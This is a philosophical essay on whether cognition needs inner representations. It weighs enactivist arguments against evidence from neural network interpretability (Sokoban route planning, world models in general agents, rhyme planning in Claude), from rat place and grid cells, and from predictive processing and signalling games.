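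The philosopher Farid Zahnoun thinks the challenge confuses what needs explaining with what explains it. An explanation of how Sally thinks about Paris needn't include a part of her that is about Paris, just as an explanation of why water is wet needn't mention wet molecules. This removes a bad reason for expecting representations, but it doesn't provide an alternative explanation.

Facchin is also an anti-representationalist, but in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* he points out that these critics were answering a stronger claim than the one Clark and Toribio made. Clark and Toribio asked for an explanation, and showing that representations aren't strictly necessary doesn't supply one. Facchin's own reply is that the challenge falsely assumes that when a thing is absent, the surroundings also lack the information needed to deal with it. A visitor who has never been to Milan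 can get from the airport to the cathedral, some 60 kilometres away, by following signs and asking people. Bartenders line up glasses in the order of the drinks they have to make, and some wasps leave a chemical mark on places they have already visited. He also cites a 1988 network that learned to tell mines from rocks by their sonar echoes, although it had no layer between input and output that could hold an inner stand-in.

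These cases suggest that dealing with absent things often requires less to happen in the head than Clark and Toribio supposed. But Facchin admits that some cases, such as dreaming, look extremely hard to explain this way, and he sets them aside as exceptional. Anyone who claims that no cognition involves representations has to explain these cases too.

Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, try to explain some of the harder cases. They start with someone catching the 17:30 train. The train is out of sight all afternoon, but the traveller deals with it through present activities, such as looking at a watch, locking the office and walking the usual way to the station. Picturing one's childhood home, down to the Jimi Hendrix poster on the bedroom wall, is harder to explain because nothing nearby guides it. Kiverstein and Rietveld propose that the person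 pretends to look around the house by preparing the actions involved without carrying them out.

They say that this readiness covaries with what an environment offers for action, so no inner model is needed. A defender of structural representation could reply that a pattern of readiness that still fits the house decades later is itself an inner model. They trace abstract thought to children's training in language, but admit that their remarks on it are only a sketch.

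### Pushing boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked targets. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner is stuck for good, and thinking ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error over 250 million steps. The network is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting the effects of its moves. It has internal feedback and runs through its three layers three times before each move.

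For each of the 64 squares, the researchers looked for the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either property can also be "never". They let the network finish each puzzle, then used its moves to label the earlier positions. A linear probe with only 160 adjustable numbers, reading the activation at a single square, recovered both properties far better than probes that read the board itself. Because "never" is the right answer for most squares, they used a score that gives the rarer answers equal weight.

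Together, the readings for the squares form routes, which usually link boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In some puzzles the network begins with an obvious route that won't work and then replaces it with a longer one that will. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network fifteen extra rounds of computation, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

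To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built two sets of 200 puzzles. In one set, the player can walk to the boxes by a short way or a long way. In the other, a box can reach its target by either a short or a long way. The network normally takes the short way. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares along the short way, and another of the probe's directions to start the network on the long way. They counted a success only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long way. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

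| Layer changed | Player rerouted | Player, random control | Box rerouted | Box, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions worked about 30% of the time in most conditions, with wide variation between attempts. Part of the effect may therefore come from disturbing squares on the short route. But the probe's directions did better in every condition, and in the third layer random directions hardly ever rerouted a box.

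Facchin is right about the surroundings in this case, since the whole board is in view and contains everything needed to solve the puzzle. But the network still has to work out a route, and a simple probe can read much of that route from the network's activations but much less from the board. Information can be present in the surroundings without being in a form that could guide the next move, so we still need to explain what happens inside the network.

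The sideboard example doesn't help much either, because the woman's curve was once a response to a real sideboard, whereas the network's state for a square always concerns a push that hasn't happened yet. Once the box leaves the square, the correct label changes to whatever will happen there next. Degenaar and Myin could answer that the state and the push go together because the state helps to produce the push. On this view, the route is like a row of railway points set in advance. This works less well for a route the network gives up before trying than for one it follows, because what is wrong with the rejected route is what *would* happen if the network followed it. However, Bush and colleagues' evidence that the network evaluates and rejects routes comes mostly from individual examples and is weaker than their evidence that it uses routes.

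Kiverstein and Rietveld hold that computational systems, unlike living things, have no purposes of their own and must rely on internal representations and programmed goals. They could therefore accept that the Sokoban network represents its route but deny that this tells us anything about people. Radical enactivists can't accept that the network represents its route, because they think content begins with public practices in which the network has never taken part.

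The network's states seem to meet all four of Yetman's conditions for representation, but it is unclear what would make one of these states false. If a state is a prediction that the box will go left, it is false if the box never does. If it is more like an instruction to push the box left, the network can fail to carry it out, but that doesn't make it false. Yetman intends his conditions only for states that describe how things are. Bush and colleagues changed the states and the behaviour changed accordingly, which fits both readings.

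In an earlier study, Jenner and colleagues (2024) examined the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero. In positions where the program found a single best line of play, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Activations on the squares involved in future moves were also unusually important in determining which move the network chose next. Bush and colleagues count this as evidence of look-ahead, but note that the study didn't investigate a wider ability to plan.

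### What a general agent must have learned

The Sokoban network has only one kind of goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what an agent must have learned if it can pursue many. They proved that any agent that does well enough at a wide range of goals with several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They set this result against Brooks's proposal that intelligent behaviour doesn't require such a model. The theorem assumes that:

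- the environment has finitely many states, and it is possible to get from any state to any other;
- the chance that an action leads from one state to another never changes;
- the agent can observe the whole state, has at least two actions, and always acts the same way given the same history and goal;
- for every goal of up to *n* steps, including choices between such goals, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

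Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and let P̂ be an estimate of P calculated from the agent's choices. For *n* greater than 1, the theorem says that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose an action works half the time, and the agent's chance of reaching its goal is always at least 90% of the best possible. If the agent can handle goals of up to 51 steps, the estimate of how often the action works will be within about 0.11 of the true value. If it can handle goals of up to 5,001 steps, the estimate will be within about 0.01.

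The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose a lever sometimes turns on a light, and we tell the agent that it will pull the lever 100 times. If it presses a red button first, it succeeds if the light turns on at most 20 times. If it presses a blue button first, it succeeds if the light turns on more than 20 times. If a competent agent presses blue, the lever probably works more than 20% of the time. We then repeat the question with other numbers in place of 20. If the agent switches to red at about 30, we learn that the lever works about 30% of the time without looking inside the agent or testing the lever.

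The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the immediate result. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities. They also tested their method on agents in a small simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though they failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's last assumption.

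In this theorem, an agent "contains" a model only in the sense that someone can extract one from its behaviour. The theorem is about the agent's policy, the rule that gives its action for each history and goal, so it applies equally to an agent that chooses each action by simulating the environment and one that looks up the same actions in an enormous table. Li and colleagues' definition of a world model is stricter, since it requires a simple map from a network's internal states. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan.

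Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to a network. The result still matters because the extraction method here is the same for every agent and isn't trained on the agent's activations, so what it recovers must come from the agent's choices. No agent could be this general without having learned how its environment behaves. That counts against the idea that reacting to the present scene is enough, but it leaves open whether Brooks was right to build robots without a central model that their other parts could use. Radical enactivists can accept the theorem too, because they already hold that past interactions attune a creature to its surroundings. The error in the formula is the error of an estimate that we calculate, and the proof doesn't refer to any inner state that could be accurate or inaccurate.

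The theorem doesn't cover the Sokoban network. A box in a corner can never come out, so the player can't get from every state to every other. The network was also trained only to solve puzzles. The case that it plans therefore depends on what Bush and colleagues found inside it.

### Thinking on paper

Degenaar and Myin end by suggesting that the kind of thinking only language users can do might involve only public symbols, such as words and numerals. People would learn it by working with these symbols, and could then continue without any symbols in front of them or in their heads.

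Mathematics is a good test because numbers send no signals, so they count as absent by Clark and Toribio's definition. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

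In some ways this supports Degenaar and Myin. The proof consists entirely of public symbols, and it meets a standard that people built into a shared program. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, so some of the reasoning presumably passed between them in writing. Current models also often write out their reasoning before they answer and can then draw on it. Facchin describes sudoku experts doing something similar when they mark the possible numbers in each empty cell.

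A proof checker only establishes whether a step is valid. At any point in a proof there are countless valid steps, most of which don't help complete it, and a mathematician has to find the useful ones. Finding them takes more than the symbols already on the page. In a language model, those symbols affect the next one only through the network's activations, so an account of how the model does mathematics has to include what the activations contribute.

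A much simpler task shows how a model can select a word before writing it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model began the second line, and it normally wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

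This counts against the idea that such thinking happens only in the writing. Degenaar and Myin can say that the model has merely acquired a readiness to write "rabbit". But the researchers could find this readiness, remove it and replace it with another, and it shaped the words leading up to the rhyme. It is therefore quite similar to what Clark and Toribio meant by a stand-in, although it could still lack content in Hutto and Myin's sense.

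The Riemann proof can't show whether mathematical thinking works in the same way, because a finished proof doesn't record how the model came to write it. Researchers could instead give a model problems that require an intermediate result, forbid it to write that result down, and look for the result in its activations. If they found it, and swapping in a different result changed the answer to match, the model could reason about abstract things without writing every step. Nanda and colleagues' network already adds numbers on a circle without writing any working, but that is a single operation. If larger models could take only one or two such steps before needing to write something down, Degenaar and Myin's suggestion would be much more plausible for long proofs than it is for rhymes.

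## Navigation, grid cells and cognitive maps

Rats can find shortcuts to food and get around in complete darkness. In the 1940s, the psychologist Edward Tolman suggested that they have a "cognitive map". Behaviourists explained what a rat did in a maze by linking stimuli directly to responses. According to *New Approaches to 3D Vision*, Tolman thought that the rat built a map of the maze, which came between the two. Philosophers now treat the rat's map as the standard example of a structural representation, largely because neuroscientists later found cells that seem to form it.

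### Place cells and grid cells

In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described neurons in the rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, that fired only or mostly when the rat was in one part of a platform and facing a particular way. Researchers call such neurons place cells. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel later argued that the hippocampus was Tolman's map. They thought the map preserved ordinary distances, was centred on the world instead of the animal, and had an innate framework.

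In 2005, researchers found grid cells in a nearby region, the medial entorhinal cortex. A grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) concludes from twenty years of research that these cells serve path integration, the tracking of an animal's position by adding up its own movements.

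A corridor with 60 positions shows why repeating patterns are useful. Giving each position its own place cell would take 60 cells. Suppose instead that there are three rings of three, four and five cells, numbered from 0, and that one cell in each ring is active at a time. At position 17, the active cells are 2, 1 and 2, the remainders when we divide 17 by 3, 4 and 5. A step forward moves each ring on by one, to 0, 2 and 3, which is the code for position 18. Twelve cells can therefore distinguish 60 positions, and a step has the same effect on the rings wherever the rat is. Dorrell and Whittington write this requirement as

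g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x)

where g(x) is the pattern of activity at position x, and W(Δx) is the change that goes with a step Δx. The change depends on the step but not on x. Real grid cells come in a handful of groups, called modules, that work somewhat like the rings but in two dimensions.

There is good evidence that animals use grid cells. When researchers removed a type of receptor from the part of the mouse brain that contains them, this disrupted the grid cells but left other spatial cells intact. The mice became worse at path integration, which means tracking their position from their own movements. But an animal could track its position this way without having a map of other places.

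The philosophical case for a map rests mainly on place cells. Cells for nearby places tend to be active together, so the relations among the cells mirror the distances between the places. Even Ramsey, who refuses to call most neurons representations, accepts that place cells are parts of an encoded map. The resemblance may be patchier than O'Keefe and Nadel thought. Jeffery (2024), in *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, concludes that over larger and more complicated spaces the map is a mosaic of fragments that differ in scale and in how well they preserve distances. A defender can reasonably reply that such a map is still useful, just as an atlas is when its pages have different scales.

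Shea raised a more serious doubt in 2014. If the rest of the brain only registers which place cell is active now, it makes no use of the relations between cells, and the cells are just a collection of separate indicators. To show that the rat has a map, researchers need evidence that its brain uses those relations.

### Firing that runs ahead of the rat

Johnson and Redish (2007) recorded place cells in rats running through mazes with T-junctions. Only one side had food on a given day, and a sound before the final turn indicated which. A rat that turned the wrong way had to run about three metres before it could try again. Trained rats often paused at the final turn. While they stood still, the cells for places along one arm fired in sequence, followed by the cells for places along the other. These sequences, called sweeps, didn't depend on which way the rat was facing.

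Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) used an open arena two metres square, with 36 marked locations. Rats alternated between looking for food at random locations and returning to a "home" location, which changed every day. The researchers recorded 250 place cells at intervals of about 20 milliseconds. When a rat paused before setting off, its place cells fired in a sequence that predicted the route it was about to take.

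These results partly answer Shea's doubt. A rat at a junction isn't yet in either arm, so the sweeps can't be indicating its current location. The cells also fire in an order that follows the layout of the maze. By 2018, Shea thought the evidence suggested that rats use this activity to plan their routes.

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto accept the recordings but not this conclusion. They point out that almost anything resembles a map in some respect, so map-like properties aren't enough, and the brain also has to use the cells as a map. For route planning, some other part of the brain would have to evaluate the routes in the sweeps and choose between them. Johnson and Redish had similarly written that the sweeps were not sufficient for considering future possibilities without some way to evaluate them and turn the result into behaviour, but nobody had shown how or where this happened.

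Segundo-Ortin and Hutto suggest that the early firing could instead be part of the action, much as a tennis player's backswing is part of the stroke and not a plan for it. This fits Pfeiffer and Foster's results fairly well, since their rats went on to take the route in the sweep. It fits Johnson and Redish's less well, because the sweeps ran down both arms of a junction and a rat can take only one. Both sweeps could be part of hesitating, but that doesn't explain what hesitating does for the rat. An obvious possibility is that it lets the rat compare the arms, though Segundo-Ortin and Hutto are right that the recordings don't show a comparison.

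### Grid cells in trained networks

In 2018, two groups reported that artificial networks had developed units resembling grid cells. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei trained networks with internal feedback to work out their position from their movements. Some units responded in grid-like patterns, though often square ones, and others responded near the walls, like the border cells found in rodents. Banino and colleagues found somewhat grid-like units in a larger network that learned to navigate by trial and error. These results suggested, but did not establish, that any system that learns to track its position will arrive at the brain's solution.

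In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested this by training more than 11,000 networks on path integration in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. They counted a network as successful if its error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold. Most networks learned the task, but few developed grid-like units.

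What mattered most was the format in which a network had to report its position. Grids didn't appear when it gave coordinates, or when it had to activate artificial place cells whose activity simply faded with distance from a preferred spot. They appeared when each artificial place cell also had a ring of inhibition around that spot. One way to write such a target is

f(d) = α_E exp(−d²/2σ_E²) − α_I exp(−d²/2σ_I²)

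where d is the distance from the preferred spot, the αs set the heights of two hills and the σs set their widths. Subtracting a wide, low hill from a narrow, high one leaves a peak surrounded by a trough. This favours patterns with a particular spacing, which is roughly why a grid appears. Real place cells don't have the trough. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that several papers described a version with both heights set to 1, but that their code used a different function. When they trained networks on the version in the papers, no grids appeared.

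The programmers' choices also determined the spacing of the grid points. Almost every network with grids had only one module, while a rat has several. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that such models would probably never have predicted grid cells if neuroscientists hadn't already discovered them.

Dorrell and Whittington are more optimistic. They note that sensitivity to settings doesn't rule a model out, since the brain might have the right settings, but they agree that the unrealistic place cells are a problem. They also cite newer models that do produce several modules. These models have to track position, distinguish as many places as possible and keep their activity within limits. Models that don't have to track position may produce hexagonal patterns, but the patterns don't line up with one another as they do within a real module.

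However, some networks that develop grid units don't need them to path-integrate. Dorrell and Whittington describe two studies in which standard recurrent networks could still path-integrate without their grid units, because they relied on other units that respond in parallel stripes. In 2025, Chu and colleagues explained that the network splits movement across the floor into movements along two lines and tracks each one separately. It then builds the grid pattern from the stripes because the training target rewards it. A probe could read information about position from these grid units, but the network doesn't use them to path-integrate. In this respect they are less like a mouse's grid cells than like tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age that the tree doesn't use. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues,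 2023) had already suggested that grid cells in brains and in trained networks probably have different origins.

### Spatial cells in networks that don't navigate

Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found grid-like behaviour in networks trained on non-spatial tasks, and took this as support for the view that grids are an effective way to represent things. The result also makes a grid pattern weaker evidence that a system is mapping space.

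In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love make a similar argument about other spatial cells. They placed a virtual camera at 289 positions in a simulated laboratory, took 24 views from each, and fed the views to networks designed to recognise objects. Linear decoders could read the camera's location, its direction and its distance from the nearest wall far better than chance. Many units met the usual criteria for place cells, border cells and head-direction cells, which fire when an animal faces a certain way. Decoding also worked on untrained networks with random weights, which contained such units too.

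Luo and colleagues then left out the units that best fitted each type and trained new decoders on the rest. Accuracy barely fell, and no more than when they left out the same number of units at random. They infer that spatial cells may have no special role in spatial cognition.

That inference goes too far. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that reading a position from a network isn't the same as navigating, and that a fairer test would remove the units from a network that has to find its way. Another noted that rodents' spatial cells keep working in the dark, which these networks couldn't explain because they depend on camera images. The analysis also leaves out grid cells. Luo and colleagues reply that they are offering a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain. The result is useful as a null hypothesis because, if a random network contains units that look like place cells, finding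 such cells in an animal can't by itself show that the animal has a map. But it doesn't explain Johnson and Redish's sweeps, because a network that processes one view at a time has no way to run through places further along the maze.

### Maps in blind agents

Wijmans and colleagues (2023) describe a better candidate for a map in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. They trained simulated agents to reach a goal at a given distance and direction from their starting point. The agents sensed only their own movement, and no part of their design was specific to maps or navigation. They still reached the goal about 95% of the time in buildings they had never been in. They used memories of roughly the last 1,000 steps, followed walls and took shortcuts. Wijmans and colleagues found maps of the surroundings in the agents' memories, along with neurons that detected collisions.

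Brooks's advice to use the world as its own best model doesn't help a blind agent. It can detect a wall by bumping into it, but to avoid the wall later it needs some lasting trace of the collision. The maps were also selective and depended on the task, unlike the complete inventory of the world that Brooks objected to. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto would presumably ask whether the agent consults the map or whether its memory only happens to contain enough information for researchers to draw one. The shortcuts show that the agent's memory affects its route, but not that the agent compares routes.

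### Has anyone observed a map in the brain?

In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Facchin argues that nobody has observed a structural representation in a brain. He checks whether brain activity has the features of ordinary maps, mainly one-to-one correspondence with the territory and a resemblance that guides behaviour.

Some famous brain maps fail as maps because their layout doesn't guide behaviour. One example is the strip of cortex where neighbouring areas respond to touch on neighbouring parts of the body. In 2016, Hartmann and colleagues connected infrared sensors to this strip in rats, sometimes in an order that matched the body's layout and sometimes not. Rats with mismatched sensors learned more slowly but eventually distinguished infrared lights just as well.

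The case for a map in the hippocampus is harder to dismiss, because changing which cells tend to activate which others would change how the brain responds. Facchin objects that place cells also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events. A map could have one dot that stood for both Paris and Rome, but he thinks it would stop being a map if nearly every dot stood for more than one thing. He also doesn't count all of a region's possible responses together as one map, since they occur at different times, while the parts of a map all exist at once.

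One could reply that a cell's role depends on the situation, just as someone can use the same pin on different maps. Facchin answers a reply of this kind by arguing that an animal's surroundings can't determine what a cell stands for when the animal is thinking about something absent. But the rats in both experiments paused inside the maze or arena they were about to cross, so their surroundings could determine which map was in use, even if not which place on it the rat was considering. Facchin's argument is therefore less decisive for the sweeps than for planning a trip somewhere else.

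He says that neural activity of the kinds he examines can't meet the conditions even in principle, though he allows that better techniques might reveal other kinds. He thinks neuroscientists must therefore either give up explaining cognition by real representations inside neural mechanisms or treat talk of maps as a convenient way to describe the brain, much as Egan does.

### What a network could show about use

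A blind agent's memory avoids some of these difficulties. At any moment, it is a single list of numbers, so all its parts exist at once. Individual neurons may still respond to many things, but researchers could look for directions that each track one part of the building. Facchin allows any material part of a structure to count, as long as we don't divide the structure arbitrarily. A direction that the network uses isn't arbitrary, although it is debatable whether it is a material part.

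Researchers could also test directly whether an agent uses its memory as a map. Suppose an agent has explored a building in which a short corridor and a long one both lead to its goal. Researchers could edit its memory so that a probe decodes a wall across the short corridor. If the agent uses its memory as a map, it should take the long corridor. The same edit should also change its route to any other goal beyond the false wall, but not its other routes. If the edit affected only the next turn, or had no effect, that would suggest that the probe can decode a map from the agent's memory but the agent doesn't use it as one.

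To meet Segundo-Ortin and Hutto's demand, researchers would also have to find where the agent evaluates its options, which would be a part of the network that responds to both routes and determines which one the agent takes. If they changed the apparent length of one route there, they should be able to predict when the agent would switch. In a rat, this means tracing signals through several brain regions, but in a network researchers can follow every connection. The experiments on the Sokoban network came fairly close. Editing its planned routes changed where the player went, but there was less evidence that the network compared the routes.

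Such a result would seriously challenge Segundo-Ortin and Hutto's position, because they say that if a system uses a structure as a map, there are strong reasons to think the structure plays a representational role. They would still deny that the structure had content. They imagine a device that tries one key after another until a lock turns. The device responds to each mismatch without representing it, and they could describe an agent's comparison of two routes in the same way.

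The result wouldn't show that rats use maps either. Dorrell and Whittington think that standard recurrent networks and brains update their estimates of position by fundamentally different mechanisms, so the networks and brains may well choose routes differently too. But the result would give neuroscientists something more specific to look for at Johnson and Redish's junction, namely cells outside the hippocampus that respond to both sweeps and whose disruption changes which way the rat turns.

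## Does learning by prediction need content?

In learning to predict Othello moves, Othello-GPT picked up the layout of a board it was never shown. According to predictive processing, a family of theories in neuroscience, brains also learn about the world by predicting their input. Nobody has to label the input, because the next input can serve as the correct answer. If this kind of learning requires inner hypotheses that can be true or false, then even a simple animal's mind has content, and radical enactivism is wrong about basic cognition.

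The theory starts from the fact that different causes can produce similar signals. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, gives the example of a tiger and a plush toy that looks like one. The brain is supposed to settle on the most probable cause, given the signals and what it has learned. To do this it uses a generative model, a system that produces the signals expected from a given cause.

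### One round of prediction and correction

A generative model has several levels. Each level predicts the activity of the level below, and the lowest predicts sensory signals. The difference between the predicted and actual activity, called the prediction error, travels back up to the level that made the prediction. That level then adjusts to reduce the error.

Suppose a middle level estimates the speed of a passing cyclist at 4, in some suitable unit. It multiplies this by a learned weight of 2 and predicts a motion signal of 8 from the eye. The actual signal is 10, so the error is 2. The level above, having settled on a child as the rider, predicts a speed of 3.5, which is 0.5 less than the current estimate. If the level moves a tenth of the way that these errors push it, its new estimate is

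4 + 0.1 × [(2 × 2) − 0.5] = 4.35

The predicted signal is now 8.7, and the error at the eye has fallen from 2 to 1.3. If the other numbers stay the same, further rounds bring the estimate to 4.7, a compromise between 5, which would fit the signal perfectly, and the 3.5 that the higher level predicted. A system that treats the signal as more reliable gives its error more influence and ends up nearer 5. If similar errors recur, learning also changes the weight of 2, but more slowly.

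In this theory, the brain can also reduce an error by acting, which is called active inference. To lift a cup, the brain predicts the sensations of lifting it, and the arm then moves so that the prediction comes true.

### A map or a readiness

Gładziejewski argues that generative models meet Ramsey's job description challenge because they work like maps. They mirror relations in the world, guide action and can run without contact with what they model, as in imagination. The system can also detect their errors, because a bad model leads to bad predictions.

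Error detection matters most here, because a tree never corrects its rings. But a prediction error is the difference between a predicted signal and the one received, and the system never compares its estimate with the actual cyclist. If the cyclist is an image on a cinema screen, the error can fall almost to zero even though nobody is riding past. In fog, the error may be large even when the estimate is accurate.

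Kiefer and Hohwy (2018), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, also base content on structural resemblance, and they propose a measure of misrepresentation. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose a system's model and evidence together imply a 95% chance of a tiger and a 5% chance of a toy, but the system's quick estimate is 80% and 20%. The divergence is

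0.8 log₂(0.8/0.95) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.05) ≈ 0.20 bits

If the system's estimate had been 95% and 5%, the divergence would be zero, even if the animal was a toy. Kiefer and Hohwy therefore discuss a second measure, which compares the estimate with the facts. Michael Kirchhoff and Ian Robertson, who defend an enactivist reading, replied in 2018 that the divergence measures only information in the sense of covariance. They are right that a distance between two sets of probabilities doesn't make either set a claim about tigers. The comparison with the facts concerns truth, but it presupposes that the estimate is about the animal.

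On the enactivist reading, brains anticipate without making claims. Piekarski (2017), in *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game*, a commentary on a paper by Hutto, says that Hutto distinguishes the predictions people make, which have content, from the embodied expectations of their brains, which don't. Someone who tries to take another step down at the bottom of a dark staircase will stumble. Hutto could say that the leg was ready for a lower floor, and that this readiness explains the stumble without a hypothesis about another step. *Of Bayes and Bullets* makes a similar suggestion about the mathematics. It points out that Bayes's rule, which scientists can use to revise their beliefs, can also adjust the settings of a control system, so an artillery computer needn't believe anything to aim a gun with it.

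Piekarski objects that Hutto can't separate people's predictions from their brains' expectations, because what happens at lower levels of the model depends on the content of predictions at higher ones. That conclusion doesn't follow. If I read a forecast of warm weather and turn off the heating, the boiler's state depends on the forecast's content, but the boiler has no content of its own.

Gärtner and Clowes (2017), in *Enactivism, Radical Enactivism and Predictive Processing*, object, more practically, that Hutto's version of predictive processing adds no explanatory value, because it keeps the same levels, errors and updates and removes only the talk of content. This is a fair criticism of the claim that radical enactivism will revolutionise cognitive science. But if the explanation is just as good without content, that also supports Hutto and Myin's view that it never needed content.

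### Bootstrap heaven and bootstrap hell

The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016), uses language to show how prediction can supply the knowledge it needs. Knowing grammar helps us to predict the next word of a sentence, but a system can learn a surprising amount of grammar by repeatedly trying to predict the next word. Clark calls this "bootstrap heaven". Hutto calls it bootstrap hell, at least for anyone who thinks the predictions have content. His argument runs roughly as follows:

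1. If perception is guesswork in the literal sense, the brain forms hypotheses about what causes its inputs and tests them.
2. A hypothesis says something about those causes that might be false, so it has content.
3. The brain has access only to its own inputs, which covary with their causes but don't say anything about them.
4. So the brain has nothing from which to form its first hypothesis.
5. Learning can't fill this gap, because on this view learning consists of testing hypotheses.

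A neural network can begin learning by prediction without a hypothesis. Before training, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each token a probability of roughly 1 in 50,000, for a loss of about 10.8. These probabilities don't express a guess about grammar or anything else, but the training program can still measure the loss and adjust the weights, and the next prediction will be slightly better.

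Clark likewise wrote, in the comments under a blog post about his book, that prediction requires "absolutely no content-understanding" by parts of the brain. Inman Harvey then asked how anyone could tell from an unlabelled wiring diagram that part of a machine was predicting something. His test cases included a thermostat and a sunflower that turns overnight to face the sunrise. Clark answered that engineers at a nuclear power plant can call one signal a prediction and another an error because of what those signals do in the whole control system. A radical enactivist can accept all of this, since the roles Clark describes involve only comparison and adjustment.

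Hutto's argument therefore works against a literal reading of "hypothesis", but not against learning by prediction, which he accepts in his own terms. Someone who thinks trained brains have content can agree that the first predictions had none, but must then explain how later predictions acquired it.

### Signals that start without meaning

Korbak thinks unsupervised learning can make this transition, and one of his two examples is the signalling game. David Lewis introduced these games in 1969, and Brian Skyrms later studied how players could learn a code without understanding it.

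In a simple version, a sender sees whether it is raining and holds up a red or a green card. A receiver, who sees only the card, takes an umbrella or leaves it. Both win if the receiver takes the umbrella on a rainy day or leaves it on a dry one. The sender chooses a card by drawing a ball from one urn on rainy days and from another on dry days. Each urn starts with one red ball and one green. The receiver draws from one urn after a red card and from another after a green card, and each of these starts with one "take" ball and one "leave" ball. After a win, both players return the balls they drew and add another of the same kind.

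At first they win half the time. Suppose the first day is wet, the sender draws red, and the receiver takes the umbrella. On the next wet day, the chance of a red card is 2/3, and the chance that the receiver will respond to red by taking the umbrella is also 2/3. Since the receiver's response to green is still a coin toss, their chance of winning on that day is

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18

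or about 61%. Their chance on a dry day falls at first, to about 42%, because a red card now favours the umbrella then too. But Skyrms and colleagues proved that when both kinds of day are equally common, this process leads to a perfectly reliable code in the long run. Luck decides which colour goes with rain. Researchers now run similar games with neural networks. In the version that *Emergent communication and learning pressures in language models* (2024) describes, the sender sees an object and composes a message, and the receiver uses the message to pick out the object or reconstruct it.

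Skyrms measures a signal's information by how it changes the probabilities. If the red card raises the chance of rain from 50% to 90%, it carries log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits, in favour of rain. Hutto and Myin would call this covariance and deny that it shows the card has come to mean "it is raining". They could add that a red card on a dry day makes the players lose but isn't a false statement. The game also doesn't determine whether the card means "it is raining" or "take the umbrella".

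Korbak also argues that Hutto and Myin need an equivalent kind of bootstrapping, since in their own story contentless creatures acquired content by adjusting to one another. This defeats any general claim that content cannot come from contentless beginnings. Hutto and Myin can still reply that the process must include public claims that people can correct. But the signalling game already has a shared code and a standard of success that neither player controls, so they would have to explain what disputing a claim adds, and why the addition creates truth rather than just a more complicated way of coordinating.

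### How much language models help Korbak

Clark's example of predicting the next word makes language models look like an obvious test of predictive processing. In one respect, the resemblance is close. If a model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "are" comes next, training pushes up the score for "are" in proportion to 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. So here too, the correction comes from subtracting what the system predicted from what occurred. But the systems differ in other ways:

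| | Predictive processing | A typical language model |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Activity at each lower level, down to the senses | The next token |
| When it uses the error | Continually, to revise its current estimates and to learn | During training, to adjust its weights |
| How signals travel | Predictions go down and errors go up | From earlier layers to later ones |
| How it acts | It moves so that its predictions come true | It writes a token, which becomes part of its next input |

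When a model predicts "are" and then writes it, the prediction comes true in a sense, but the program running the model only selects a likely token. Nothing calculates an error or tries to reduce one. If a user then types words to which the model gave a low probability, they change its activations, but the model doesn't compare them with its prediction. The success of language models therefore shows what training on prediction errors can achieve, but it isn't direct evidence that brains correct themselves level by level.

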